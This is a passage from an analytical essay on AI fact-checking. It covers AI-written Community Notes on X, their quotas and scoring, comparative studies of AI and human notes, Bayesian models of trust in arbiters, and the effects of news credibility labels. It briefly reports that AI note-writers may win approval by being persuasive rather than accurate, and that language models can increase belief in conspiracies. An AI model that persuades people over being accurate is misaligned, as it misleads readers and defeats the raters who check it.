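- A second model scores whether each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of past successful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

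These tests screen out spam and rants, but they don't check whether a note is true or whether the linked page supports it. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 went on to publish.

After that, the number of notes an AI may submit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (shown − rejected) ÷ (shown + rejected + undecided)

If raters approve 18 of an AI's 100 notes, reject 4 and leave 78 undecided, its hit rate is 14%, because rejections are subtracted from approvals. The higher the hit rate, the more notes the AI can write each day, and this limit rises steeply.

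| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

At 14%, the limit is 170. X also caps sudden increases in volume and cuts a writer to two notes a day if raters reject eight of its last ten decided notes.

The quota protects volunteers from large numbers of bad notes, but it also gives developers a strong reason to prefer subjects on which the camps already agree. At 2024 success rates and with no rejections, an AI writer that covered only the US election (6.9%) could submit 28 notes a day, while one that covered only scams (39%) could submit 500. The real gap is probably smaller, because the quota calculation can leave out notes that hardly anyone rated, and AI writers have since done better on politics than those figures imply.

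### One company's model writes half of the notes

AI writers' output grew very quickly. By November 2025 the most prolific contributor was an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle, which had published 1,143 notes and had 174 approved (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*). By May 2026 eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of the notes visible on X, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In June a single system, the Community Writer, which SpaceXAI runs and built on Grok, produced 52% of visible notes.

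In the Community Writer, one model predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note, two versions of Grok research those posts and draft notes, and filters discard drafts that raters would probably not approve. In June the largest of its feeds held 682,889 posts. The first model passed 17% of them, Grok drafted notes for 76,787, the filters let through notes on 8,981, and raters approved notes on 946. Another model tracks the votes as they arrive and can delete a note after as few as three if it predicts the note will fail.

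Miller and colleagues interpret the result as more help for the same human judges. The Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. Across all writers, the number of notes shown per day rose by 86% in about a year. The company's system gets no privileged access, its code is public, and its notes go through the same scoring as everyone else's. Human raters still decided which notes appeared. X's Keith Coleman told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on the site shows how much people value them.

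Indicator takes the opposite view, that a project meant to widen the range of voices has given a few operators control of fact-checking. With the Community Writer, this worry centers on one company, which now makes the model, writes half of the displayed notes, and sets the scoring rule, entry tests and quotas. Its owner also posts about politics on the site, and earlier changes to Grok's instructions show that a developer can alter what the model treats as evidence.

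Each reading is right about a different step. Raters from two camps make it harder for a slanted note to appear, whoever wrote it, and they have caught some bad ones. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found AI notes that treated Donald Trump as a former president or a private citizen, and raters kept them off the site. But raters have no say over the posts that the Community Writer passes over, and they may never see a note that it deletes after three votes. Human writers can fill those gaps. Among posts with a successful note in June, 30% had no AI proposal and 42% had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take the 42% to mean that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied, though some may never have come across the post.

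Raters' approval is also imperfect evidence that a note is accurate. SpaceXAI trains the Community Writer on what raters have found helpful and filters its drafts for the same quality. This should help its notes win approval, and some of that improvement could come from being persuasive instead of being right. One filter compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages, which should catch some errors. But Miller and colleagues counted approvals, views and ratings in their evaluation, and didn't independently check the notes' accuracy.

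Grok now also writes many of the notes that its replies draw on, so when a reply and a note agree, the human ratings of the note may be the only independent check.

Rejected notes can also mislead people. In October 2025 Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly dated a new MSNBC clip of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but contributors can see drafts, and screenshots of this one spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

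### Whether AI notes are better

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok for research and an OpenAI model for writing. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. But AI writers could only work on posts that enough users had already flagged, so they usually started later. Their median note got 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the formula marks down notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker looked at individual ratings, the AI notes were rated higher. They also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and the AI notes averaged 0.21, compared with 0.18 for human notes.

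Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on the scale from 0 to 1, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. This gap matters because a note needs support from both camps to be shown. The AI notes' advantage also looks modest when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. These raters gave both notes the same rating 71% of the time, and when they preferred one, they chose the AI note in 54.4% of cases.

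Raters more often said that the AI notes cited good sources and less often called the notes argumentative, which helps to explain the gap. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for human writers. Its typical fault was correcting posts that did not need it, such as jokes. Raters said the note was not needed in 36.6% of the less favourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes.

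R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (June 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion with a broader method, covering seven months and all 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts. R Street is an American think tank that opposes European-style platform regulation. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that got a verdict, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. On politics, X showed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes.

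Part of this lead comes from how the study counts notes. Human contributors, unlike AI writers, can also write notes saying that a post is *not* misleading, and 17.6% of human notes did so. X never displays such notes, so they count as failures for the humans. Without them, the human rate rises from 8.9% to about 10.9%. The AI accounts also chose among posts that users had flagged, while humans could write about any post. Li and Bakker avoid most of these problems by comparing notes on the same posts, and they find a smaller advantage.

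R Street sees the shortage of ratings as the main bottleneck and proposes using AI raters to help, with their ratings counting for less than human ones. This would save volunteers' time. But if the defence of AI-written notes is that people decide what appears, each AI rating slightly weakens it.

### No notes for posts that are true

Community Notes doesn't display notes that confirm a post. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found this ban in both X's documentation and the scoring code, where the rules that award Helpful status skip every note marked "not misleading". X suspended verdicts on such notes in March 2022, saying that raters often thought the posts didn't need a note. It later let raters reject these notes again, but not approve them for display. X says it plans to change this.

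To find out what people doubt, Wack and Warren collected 47,899 public requests from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok whether a post was true. Grok rated 51.4% of the posts true if we exclude those where its answer was mixed or it gave no verdict, and 40.0% if we include them. Much of the doubt users expressed was therefore about claims that Grok rated true, and Community Notes can publish only objections to such claims. Contributors still wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the posts in the main sample, and raters marked them Helpful more often than the critical notes, 60.6% of the time against 50.0%.

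These figures depend on Grok's own verdicts, which are not a reliable measure of truth. On a sample of the same posts, Perplexity's model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, but two AI models can make the same mistakes. Wack and Warren also cite a study in which an earlier version of Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so disagreement with one of them doesn't show that Grok was wrong. The exact share of true posts is therefore uncertain, but it would be negligible only if Grok's errors leaned very heavily toward calling false posts true.

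The rule also makes the absence of a note hard to interpret. A post may have no note because it is accurate, because nobody wrote one, because too few people rated the note, or because the camps disagreed. Only 3.3% of the posts that users had asked Grok about had a displayed note when Wack and Warren checked. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

Grok usually answers much sooner than a Community Note appears, with a median reply time of 59 seconds. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence. Notes nearly always include a link, so a reader who waits for one can usually check it.

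## Whether people accept a verdict from an arbiter they distrust

A correct verdict helps only the readers who give it some weight. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true, and an arbiter calls it false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the reader's new odds that the claim is true:

new odds = old odds × P("false" verdict, if the claim is true) ÷ P("false" verdict, if the claim is false)

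A reader who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true gives it odds of 7 to 3. If an arbiter then calls the claim false, and the reader believes the arbiter is right 90% of the time, the odds are multiplied by 0.1 ÷ 0.9 and belief falls to 21%. A second reader starts at the same odds but thinks the arbiter is biased against such claims, calling them false 80% of the time when they are true and 90% of the time when they are false. This reader multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.9, so belief falls only to 67%. Neither reader has reasoned badly, but they disagree about the arbiter, and the verdict alone can't settle that disagreement.

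### How a verdict can cost an arbiter trust

Many people are probably unsure whether the arbiter is reliable or biased. A reliable arbiter would have a 34% chance of calling this claim false (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), and a biased one an 83% chance (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9). The verdict is therefore evidence of bias, and a reader who thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that the arbiter is reliable at 34 ÷ (34 + 83), or 29%. The reader's belief in the claim falls from 70% to 54%, so the correction has partly worked, but the next one will work less well because the reader now trusts the arbiter less.

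The table shows this reader receiving three "false" verdicts and then a "true" one, each on a new claim the reader thinks is 70% likely.

| Verdict | Belief in that claim afterwards | Belief that the arbiter is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 70% | 50% |
| First "false" | 54% | 29% |
| Second "false" | 61% | 14% |
| Third "false" | 64% | 6% |
| "True" | 85% | 21% |

One "true" verdict more than triples the reader's trust, because a biased arbiter would seldom give it. But most arbiters rarely confirm claims. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations rated a claim true, and Community Notes displays no confirmations at all. Fact-checkers have a good reason to confirm so few claims, since they pick ones that look doubtful. Still, a reader who suspects them of bias against one side will rarely see a verdict that could remove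 the suspicion. Grok does better because users choose the claims it checks, and about half of its clear verdicts are "true".

### How a slight bias can produce opposite loyalties

In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) offer an explanation of how two people could form opposite views of the same source. In their economic model, people never learn the truth about the issues in the news. They judge each source by how well its reports match their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume to be unbiased.

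A source and a reader can agree for two reasons: both are tracking the truth, or both lean the same way. The reader credits all of the agreement to truth. In a simple version, where every quantity is a correlation between −1 and 1 and readers know how accurate their own reasoning is, this gives:

perceived accuracy = true accuracy + (source's slant × reader's slant) ÷ accuracy of the reader's reasoning

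Suppose readers' own reasoning is poor, with an accuracy of 0.1, and has a slant of just 0.05 towards their party. A neutral outlet has an accuracy of 0.6, while two partisan outlets each have an accuracy of 0.3 and a slant of 0.8.

| Outlet | True accuracy | As a conservative sees it | As a liberal sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Conservative | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Liberal | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

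Each reader trusts their own side's outlet more than the neutral one, which is twice as accurate, and thinks the other side's outlet is worse than useless. The division by 0.1 causes this. People who know their own judgement is weak expect even a perfect source to match it only slightly, so they take a slight match as a sign of high accuracy. If their reasoning had an accuracy of 0.5 and the same slant, the conservative would rate the conservative outlet at 0.38, close to its true accuracy.

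In the full model, readers can also become overconfident in their own reasoning and trust neutral sources too little. Gentzkow and colleagues find that disagreement can be about as large when people see every source as when they see only sources on their own side.

This is a theory, and it assumes that readers never find out who was right. That assumption suits disputes about the extent of election fraud better than disputes about the location of a burning building. The theory fits a 2020 Pew survey that Gentzkow and colleagues cite, in which 75% of conservative Republicans trusted news from Fox News and 77% of liberal Democrats distrusted it. But the same pattern would appear if people simply adopted the opinions of their party's leaders, so the survey can't confirm the mechanism.

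### Republicans ask Grok, Democrats ask Perplexity

People on X already choose between AI arbiters partly along party lines. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected every English-language fact-checking request that users made to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. The count varies by version of the paper. An early version had the almost 1.4 million requests that Indicator reported, and the February 2026 version has 1,671,841. According to Wack and Warren, the latest version, from September 2026, is retitled *Fact-checking using AI* and has 1,555,275. The results below come from the February version, except where the comparison with fact-checkers cites the September one.

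Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. In a summary on the social network Bluesky, Rand puts the gap at 59% for Grok and 16% for Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Grok's verdicts therefore often went against the party whose members use it most. If Republicans expect Grok to favour their side, its verdict against a Republican post should persuade them more than the same verdict from a fact-checker they think is hostile.

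When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. In those cases, a Republican who asked Grok and a Democrat who asked Perplexity would get opposite answers, and each could cite an AI in support.

Neither chatbot matched human fact-checkers especially well, but the humans did not match one another especially well either:

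| Version of the study | Posts | AI agreement with fact-checkers | Fact-checkers' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 100 | Grok bot 54.5%, Perplexity bot 57.7% | 64.0% |
| September 2026 | 188 | Grok-3 57.9% | 59.3% |

In February, both bots' agreement rates were significantly below the human rate, but those of the Grok versions that the researchers accessed directly, outside X, were not. By September, the gap for Grok-3 had narrowed to 1.4 points, mainly because the humans agreed with each other less often on the larger sample. The three hired professionals often disagreed about the same post, and a reader who distrusts fact-checkers could fairly cite this. However, disagreement can mean "false" against "partly false" as well as "false" against "true", so these rates make the verdicts look more arbitrary than they are.

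Renault and colleagues then ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks moved beliefs towards the verdict about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Responses split by party when participants learned that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they learned that it came from Perplexity. The name alone evidently changed how much weight people gave a verdict, as the Bayesian example predicts for an arbiter with a partisan reputation. The results do not show that either party ignored Grok.

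Grok's answers may also not match its reputation. In a study reported in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans judged how major AI models handled contentious political questions and rated Grok's answers the most left-wing. Even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in almost all the models. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, adds that developers or users can prompt many models to be more neutral, and that more people then trust the answers.

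Perhaps few users ask Grok often enough to judge it from experience rather than by its reputation. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that 76.8% of users had called on Grok only once. The true share is lower, because a random sample of exchanges includes only one of the several requests that many people made. But only 17.8% of the prompts asked Grok to verify something, so most people in the study had probably seen few of its verdicts on their own questions.

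### Warning labels and people who distrust fact-checkers

Fact-checkers' warning labels can influence even people who distrust fact-checkers. Cameron Martel and David Rand tested the labels with more than 14,000 Americans, half of whom saw them on false headlines. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, reports that the labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Among people with low trust in fact-checkers, the labels still reduced sharing by more than 16%.

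These results fit the Bayesian model if most distrust is milder than the second reader's. Someone can think fact-checkers are biased and still think they are much more likely to call a claim false when it is false than when it is true. Suppose a reader expects an arbiter to call such claims false 55% of the time when they are true and 90% of the time when they are false. The reader's belief then falls from 70% to 59%, a relative drop of 16%. But sharing less doesn't necessarily mean believing less, since a person who doesn't believe a label may still avoid posting something that friends will see marked as false.

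Chatbots can also change the minds of people with opposing politics. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, built two versions of a fact-checking chatbot on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect a left-leaning ideology, and the other did the same for the right. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and then rated their trust again. In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots. In the second, 293 people chose one.

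Participants' trust in a headline moved in the direction of the verdict whichever chatbot gave it. In the first experiment, correct verdicts on true headlines raised trust slightly more when the chatbot's politics matched the participant's. A random participant's change in trust with a matching chatbot was larger than a random change with an opposing one only 11 percentage points more often than it was smaller. The chatbot's politics mattered mainly when it confirmed a headline unwelcome to the participant's side. They made no detectable difference for false headlines.

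There are three reasons to expect less from an opposing chatbot outside the laboratory:

- Everyone had to talk to the chatbot before rating a headline again, and no group gave a second rating without it. Some participants may have moved because they thought the researchers expected it.
- Both chatbots had instructions to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, so they often relied on the same evidence.
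- Neither chatbot had a famous owner or a public record of political disputes, as Grok does.

The second experiment also suggests that people often avoid an opposing chatbot when they have a choice. In that experiment, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. He and colleagues found that conservatives who had chosen their chatbot trusted true headlines less than liberals did, even after correct verdicts. They suggest this may be partly because conservatives distrust sites like Snopes, as earlier research had found.

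### Whether people prefer a human or a machine

An AI arbiter could avoid the suspicion that partisans feel towards journalists, since many people see machines as impartial. Experimental results differ on who responds this way. In a study run in two countries, AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives, while conservatives responded about equally to both, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026). Hegemann, in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, showed simulated posts to 1,450 Republicans, and concluded on the LSE USAPP blog (2025) that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce their engagement with such posts. The results may conflict partly because the first study measured belief and the second measured engagement.

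The mixed results make sense if people hold both favourable and unfavourable views of machines. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this at Penn State in *When an AI Says It Is False*. They showed 291 American adults posts that either an AI or human fact-checkers had supposedly marked as false. One group got evidence that contradicted the post, another got a warning about suspicious wording, and a third got no explanation.

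Participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally. Those who thought of algorithms as objective and precise trusted the AI more, and those who thought it lacked human judgement trusted it less. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) explains that these two views cancel out. People trusted AI more to scan for telltale wording and trusted humans more to piece together evidence from several sources. The belief that humans are better at piecing together evidence may be out of date, since today's AI agents search and compare sources well. With about 145 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller gap in trust.

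Participants understood an AI's explanation better when it was based on evidence rather than wording, but evidence-based explanations also made them more likely to think that a machine lacks the necessary judgement. They still preferred some explanation to none.

Telling readers that AI was involved does not seem to weaken a fact-check much. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, found in three experiments with 3,978 people that fact-checks still helped readers tell true claims from false ones when the label disclosed AI's involvement. Taken with the experiment on Grok and Perplexity, this suggests that readers object more to a particular company's AI than to AI in general.

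The JMIR article notes that researchers know far less about public views of AI fact-checkers than of human ones. It also describes a study by Martel and colleagues on what makes human judges legitimate. Democrats and Republicans both preferred experts to ordinary people by default, but they trusted a jury of ordinary people at least as much as experts if it was large, had discussed the case, and represented both parties equally. Community Notes gives the parties only roughly equal representation and has no discussion stage. An AI arbiter meets none of the three conditions, although a company could ask such a jury to review a sample of the AI's verdicts.

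Asking an AI for the verdict may at least protect the person who asks from personal attacks. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 replies that challenged false posts. Personal attacks followed 36 of the 50 replies that people wrote in their own words, and none of the 50 that used Grok. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Grok group included people who only asked whether a post was true, which is less provocative than calling it false. The absence of attacks also doesn't mean that anyone accepted the correction.

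### Arguments instead of labels

A conversation can give people reasons they can assess for themselves, so it may depend less on trust in the arbiter than a label does. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested such conversations with people who believed a conspiracy theory. GPT-4 responded to the specific evidence each participant gave. According to Rand, brief conversations reduced belief by about 20%. The effect lasted more than two months and extended to people with entrenched beliefs.

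Belief fell by only about a fifth on average, but that is still a large change for people whom many researchers had thought almost impossible to persuade. It is also evidence against the strongest version of the echo chamber theory, although believers who dismiss all outsiders are probably less likely to join a university study or agree to talk to a chatbot.

The effect does not seem to depend on special trust in AI. *Human-AI dialogue research*, by Rand, Pennycook and Costello, lists a 2025 follow-up in which AI dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought they were talking to a person. This suggests that the content of the replies explains much of the effect. A generic fact-check of a theory about the September 11 attacks can't be tailored to the detail that convinced a particular reader, whereas a chatbot can prompt the reader for that detail and respond to it.

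Language models can also persuade people of falsehoods. In a later study by Costello and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, they were "as effective at increasing conspiracy belief as decreasing it". Rand's team adds that telling the model not to lie might help. Most people in these conversations could not check every fact the AI gave them, so they still had to trust it, even if they felt they were judging the argument. A chatbot that persuades people who distrust it is useful only if its developer has made it honest and accurate, and people can't tell whether it is from how convincing it sounds.

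### When the verdict is wrong or unsure

Early AI fact-checkers gave enough wrong verdicts to cancel out the benefit of the right ones. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans, some of whom also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT labelled 90% of the false headlines false. But it labelled only 15% of the true headlines true and 20% false, and gave no clear verdict on the rest.

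DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false headlines that they believe. Fact-checks by humans raised it by 18 points. Those by ChatGPT lowered it by 4.5 points, a change small enough to be chance. Two kinds of error explain most of this drop:

- Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points. These were 4 of the 20 true headlines, so they lowered discernment by about 2.6 points.
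- Belief in false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. These were 2 of the 20 false headlines, so they lowered it by about 0.9 points.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a test of AI's accuracy, because by 2026 the two chatbots that He and colleagues built on GPT-5.1 labelled between 80% and 91% of true headlines correctly. It also doesn't show that people prefer human fact-checkers, because the human fact-checks were presumably far more accurate and participants did not learn who had written them.

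People also still follow wrong verdicts. The table shows the average change in trust, on the five-point scale, in He and colleagues' two experiments.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
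| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a right one raised it. If the chatbot in the first experiment always answered "true" or "false", it would need to be right about 51% of the time to leave average trust in true headlines unchanged. People resisted wrong verdicts more when the headline was false, perhaps because the headline seemed implausible.

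Participants therefore had a limited ability to reject bad verdicts, and readers who are more suspicious of an arbiter are partly protected from its mistakes. A campaign to raise trust in AI fact-checkers would increase the effect of their errors as well as their correct answers. Readers would benefit more from trusting an arbiter only on the kinds of claim where it has a good record. To do that, they need to know its error rate on different subjects, which few developers publish for news claims.

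"Unverifiable" is harder to interpret. It can be the only honest answer about breaking news, yet readers did not treat it as neutral. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, people were more likely to believe false headlines when ChatGPT 3.5 was uncertain about them. In He and colleagues' experiments, an "Unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines, while trust in true ones fell in one experiment and rose in the other. The wording may explain some of this difference. ChatGPT often wrote that a claim was possible but that it had no information, which readers could take as mild support, whereas "Unverifiable" at the top of an answer looks more like a warning. A developer could test several wordings on claims whose truth later became known and choose the one that changed readers' beliefs least.

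## How existing news habits limit the effect of choosing sources for people

In most experiments on labels and chatbots, researchers show participants the verdict, but in daily life people decide what to open. An arbiter can try to steer them by rating outlets, demoting some in a feed or recommending others, but selective exposure and inertia limit the effect. Selective exposure is the tendency to choose sources that fit one's existing views. Inertia matters because people often read an outlet just because they read it last week.

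Steering can fail in three ways. People may never meet the credibility layer. They may meet it and keep their habits. Or they may change what they read and keep their beliefs. A simple product covers the first two:

effect on reading = share of people reached × share of their reading affected × change in that reading

As an invented example, suppose 5% of people install a browser extension that labels unreliable sites, 4% of their news visits are to such sites, and the labels cut those visits by a quarter. The labels would then change five in every 10,000 of the public's news visits (0.05 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.0005). If a platform instead turned the labels on for 60% of the public, they would change 12 times as many visits, but that is still only 60 in every 10,000.

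The product assumes that the people reached read much like everyone else. Take 1,000 people who all read the same amount of news. Fifty of them do 30% of their reading on unreliable sites, and the other 950 do 1%. If 100 people install the extension, the result depends heavily on who they are:

| Who installs it | Share of their reading affected | Cut in unreliable reading, as a share of all news reading |
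|---|---|---|
| 100 of the 950 | 1% | 0.025% |
| 100 people at random | 2.45% | 0.061% |
| All 50 heavy readers and 50 others | 15.5% | 0.39% |

The same number of installations has about 15 times the effect if it includes the heavy readers, who might be expected to want the extension least.

The third failure also depends on how much people's beliefs change for a given change in what they read. In experiments, this effect ranges from too small to detect to quite large.

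### How much partisan reading there is to change

Most people see little political news of any kind, so those who worry about partisan habits often overestimate how much partisan news others see. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on all active adult Facebook users in the United States in the summer of 2020. News made up 6.7% of what the median user saw, and political content 6.9%. *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models* reports that news makes up only 1.4% of the feed, presumably under a narrower definition, and that about one in 300 clicks out of social media leads to substantive news.

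The median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from the other side. Sources include friends, so a conservative cousin's holiday photos count as like-minded content for a conservative user. Only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, but with 231 million monthly users, that is still more than 45 million people.

*Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (2022) found that about 17% of Americans had a one-sided news diet on television, compared with about 4% online. It counts Fox News as right-wing and MSNBC as left-wing, and uses both a strict and a lenient definition for outlets in between. PolitiFact reports that the political scientist David Broockman and David Rothschild of Microsoft Research also found television diets more persistent than online ones. This limits what a credibility layer can do, because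 labels, notes and chatbots are nearly all online.

### What NewsGuard's labels changed

*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of outlet labels in people's own browsers. In May and June 2020, the researchers asked a sample of Americans whether they would install a browser extension, then offered a random part of the sample an incentive to install NewsGuard's. The extension showed NewsGuard's old green and red shields in search results and social media feeds. Both surveys were completed by 3,337 people, 968 of whom shared their browsing data.

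After about three weeks, Aslett and colleagues found no sign that the encouraged group was reading less from unreliable sites or more from reliable ones. Their estimates rule out an average effect on reading larger than 0.09 standard deviations. They also detected no change in trust in the media or in belief in ten widely shared claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, six of which were false.

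The paper gives an installation rate of 95% in its results but 57% in its methods. Even at 57%, the largest plausible effect on those who installed the extension would be about 0.09 ÷ 0.57 = 0.16 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small.

The labels had little to correct. More than 65% of the people with browsing data had visited no unreliable sites in the weeks before the experiment, and the sites people read had an average score of 87.6. Participants also had few chances to compare ratings side by side in search results, since the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages.

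The labels also gave most partisan readers no reason to change. Fox News and CNN both had green shields, so someone who read only Fox saw the same approval as someone who read only CNN. By September 2022, Fox had fallen below the pass mark. If the experiment had run then, the extension would have marked one of the country's biggest outlets as unreliable, and NewsGuard's decision would have sharply increased the share of reading affected. It is unclear whether Fox's readers would have switched to other outlets.

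The only encouraging result was among the tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets. The sites they read scored 5.4% higher on average during the experiment and 8.6% higher in the two weeks afterwards. A reader whose sites averaged 60 would move to about 63 and then 65. Guess said in Nieman Lab's *Do browser extensions keep anyone away from fake news sites?* (2022) that lasting effects like this are really rare.

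I would not lean on it much.

The group had only about 97 people, split between those who got the encouragement and those who did not, and Aslett and colleagues had not planned the comparison. The larger rise also came after NewsGuard started charging for the extension and the shields stopped showing ratings to people who did not pay. Aslett and colleagues suggest that people had learned from the labels by then, but chance could also produce this pattern in such a small group.

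### Pages that people follow without choosing them

Economists usually explain selective exposure by saying that people either enjoy news that agrees with them or, as in Gentzkow and colleagues' model, think it is more accurate. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2026) adds a third explanation, that many people never made a deliberate choice. In the paper's survey of Facebook users, 72% said they typically came to follow a news page because someone had shared its content or Facebook had recommended it, and 70% could not remember the last page they had followed.

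The pages these users followed were also, on average, 15.1 points less reliable on NewsGuard's scale than the mix they described as ideal, and more partisan. Users judged the political slant of their pages fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61 between perceived and actual slant. The correlation for reliability was only 0.19, so reliability ratings should have given them new information.

In early 2025 Braghieri and colleagues tested whether that information was enough. They gave some participants reliability ratings, gave others a screen where they could follow or unfollow news pages with one click, and gave a third group both:

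| What participants got | News pages added per person | Average reliability of pages followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 0.09 | No detectable change |
| Prompt to choose again, without ratings | 1.90 | No significant change |
| Both | 2.00 | Up 0.21 standard deviations |

The prompt also made the mix of pages people followed less partisan, whether or not it included ratings. The share of pages from the other political side more than tripled. Four weeks later, participants had unfollowed only 5% of the pages they had added. Following a page more than doubled the chance that they visited its website. The results were similar among participants who were told that the researchers could no longer see their choices, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain much.

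This helps explain the NewsGuard result. People see the shield rating while scrolling, when they are not deciding which outlets to follow. The same rating seems to be much more useful when they are choosing outlets.

But someone has to choose which outlets to offer. Braghieri and colleagues offered each person 12 new outlets from across the political spectrum and left out those with low reliability scores. Over the next four weeks, only 6.3% of the people who got the prompt without ratings added any outlet that was not on the list. Their choices were not random, and moved them towards the mix they had said they wanted. Still, a platform that offered different outlets could probably have moved them towards a different mix. The experiment also did not measure political beliefs.

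People also choose among the items already on their screens, so inertia is only part of the explanation. Ronald Robertson and colleagues (2023) recorded what Google Search showed American users around the 2018 and 2020 elections, and which news those users went on to visit. The news they visited was more partisan and less reliable than the news in Google's results. Fairly balanced search results therefore don't guarantee balanced reading.

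### When people do read something else

Several field experiments went beyond labels and changed which sources people used. In one, Broockman and his colleague Joshua Kalla recruited 763 Fox News viewers who typically watched about 14 hours of the channel a week, according to Fortune (2022). In September 2020 they paid more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead and quizzed them on what they had seen, the Columbia Journalism Review reports.

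Andrew Guess and colleagues tested a milder intervention in *The consequences of online partisan media* (2021). During the 2018 midterm campaign, they asked a third of participants to make Fox News their browser's home page and another third to use the left-leaning HuffPost, while the rest kept their existing home pages.

The other three experiments took place on social media. Levy (2024), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, offered Facebook users subscriptions to either liberal or conservative outlets. Nyhan and colleagues worked with Meta to demote posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups for three months around the 2020 election, in an experiment with 23,377 users. Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, asked people in France and Germany to follow two mainstream news accounts on Instagram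 or WhatsApp for two weeks. A control group followed accounts about topics such as cooking and cinema.

| Experiment | Change in reading or viewing | Change in belief | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
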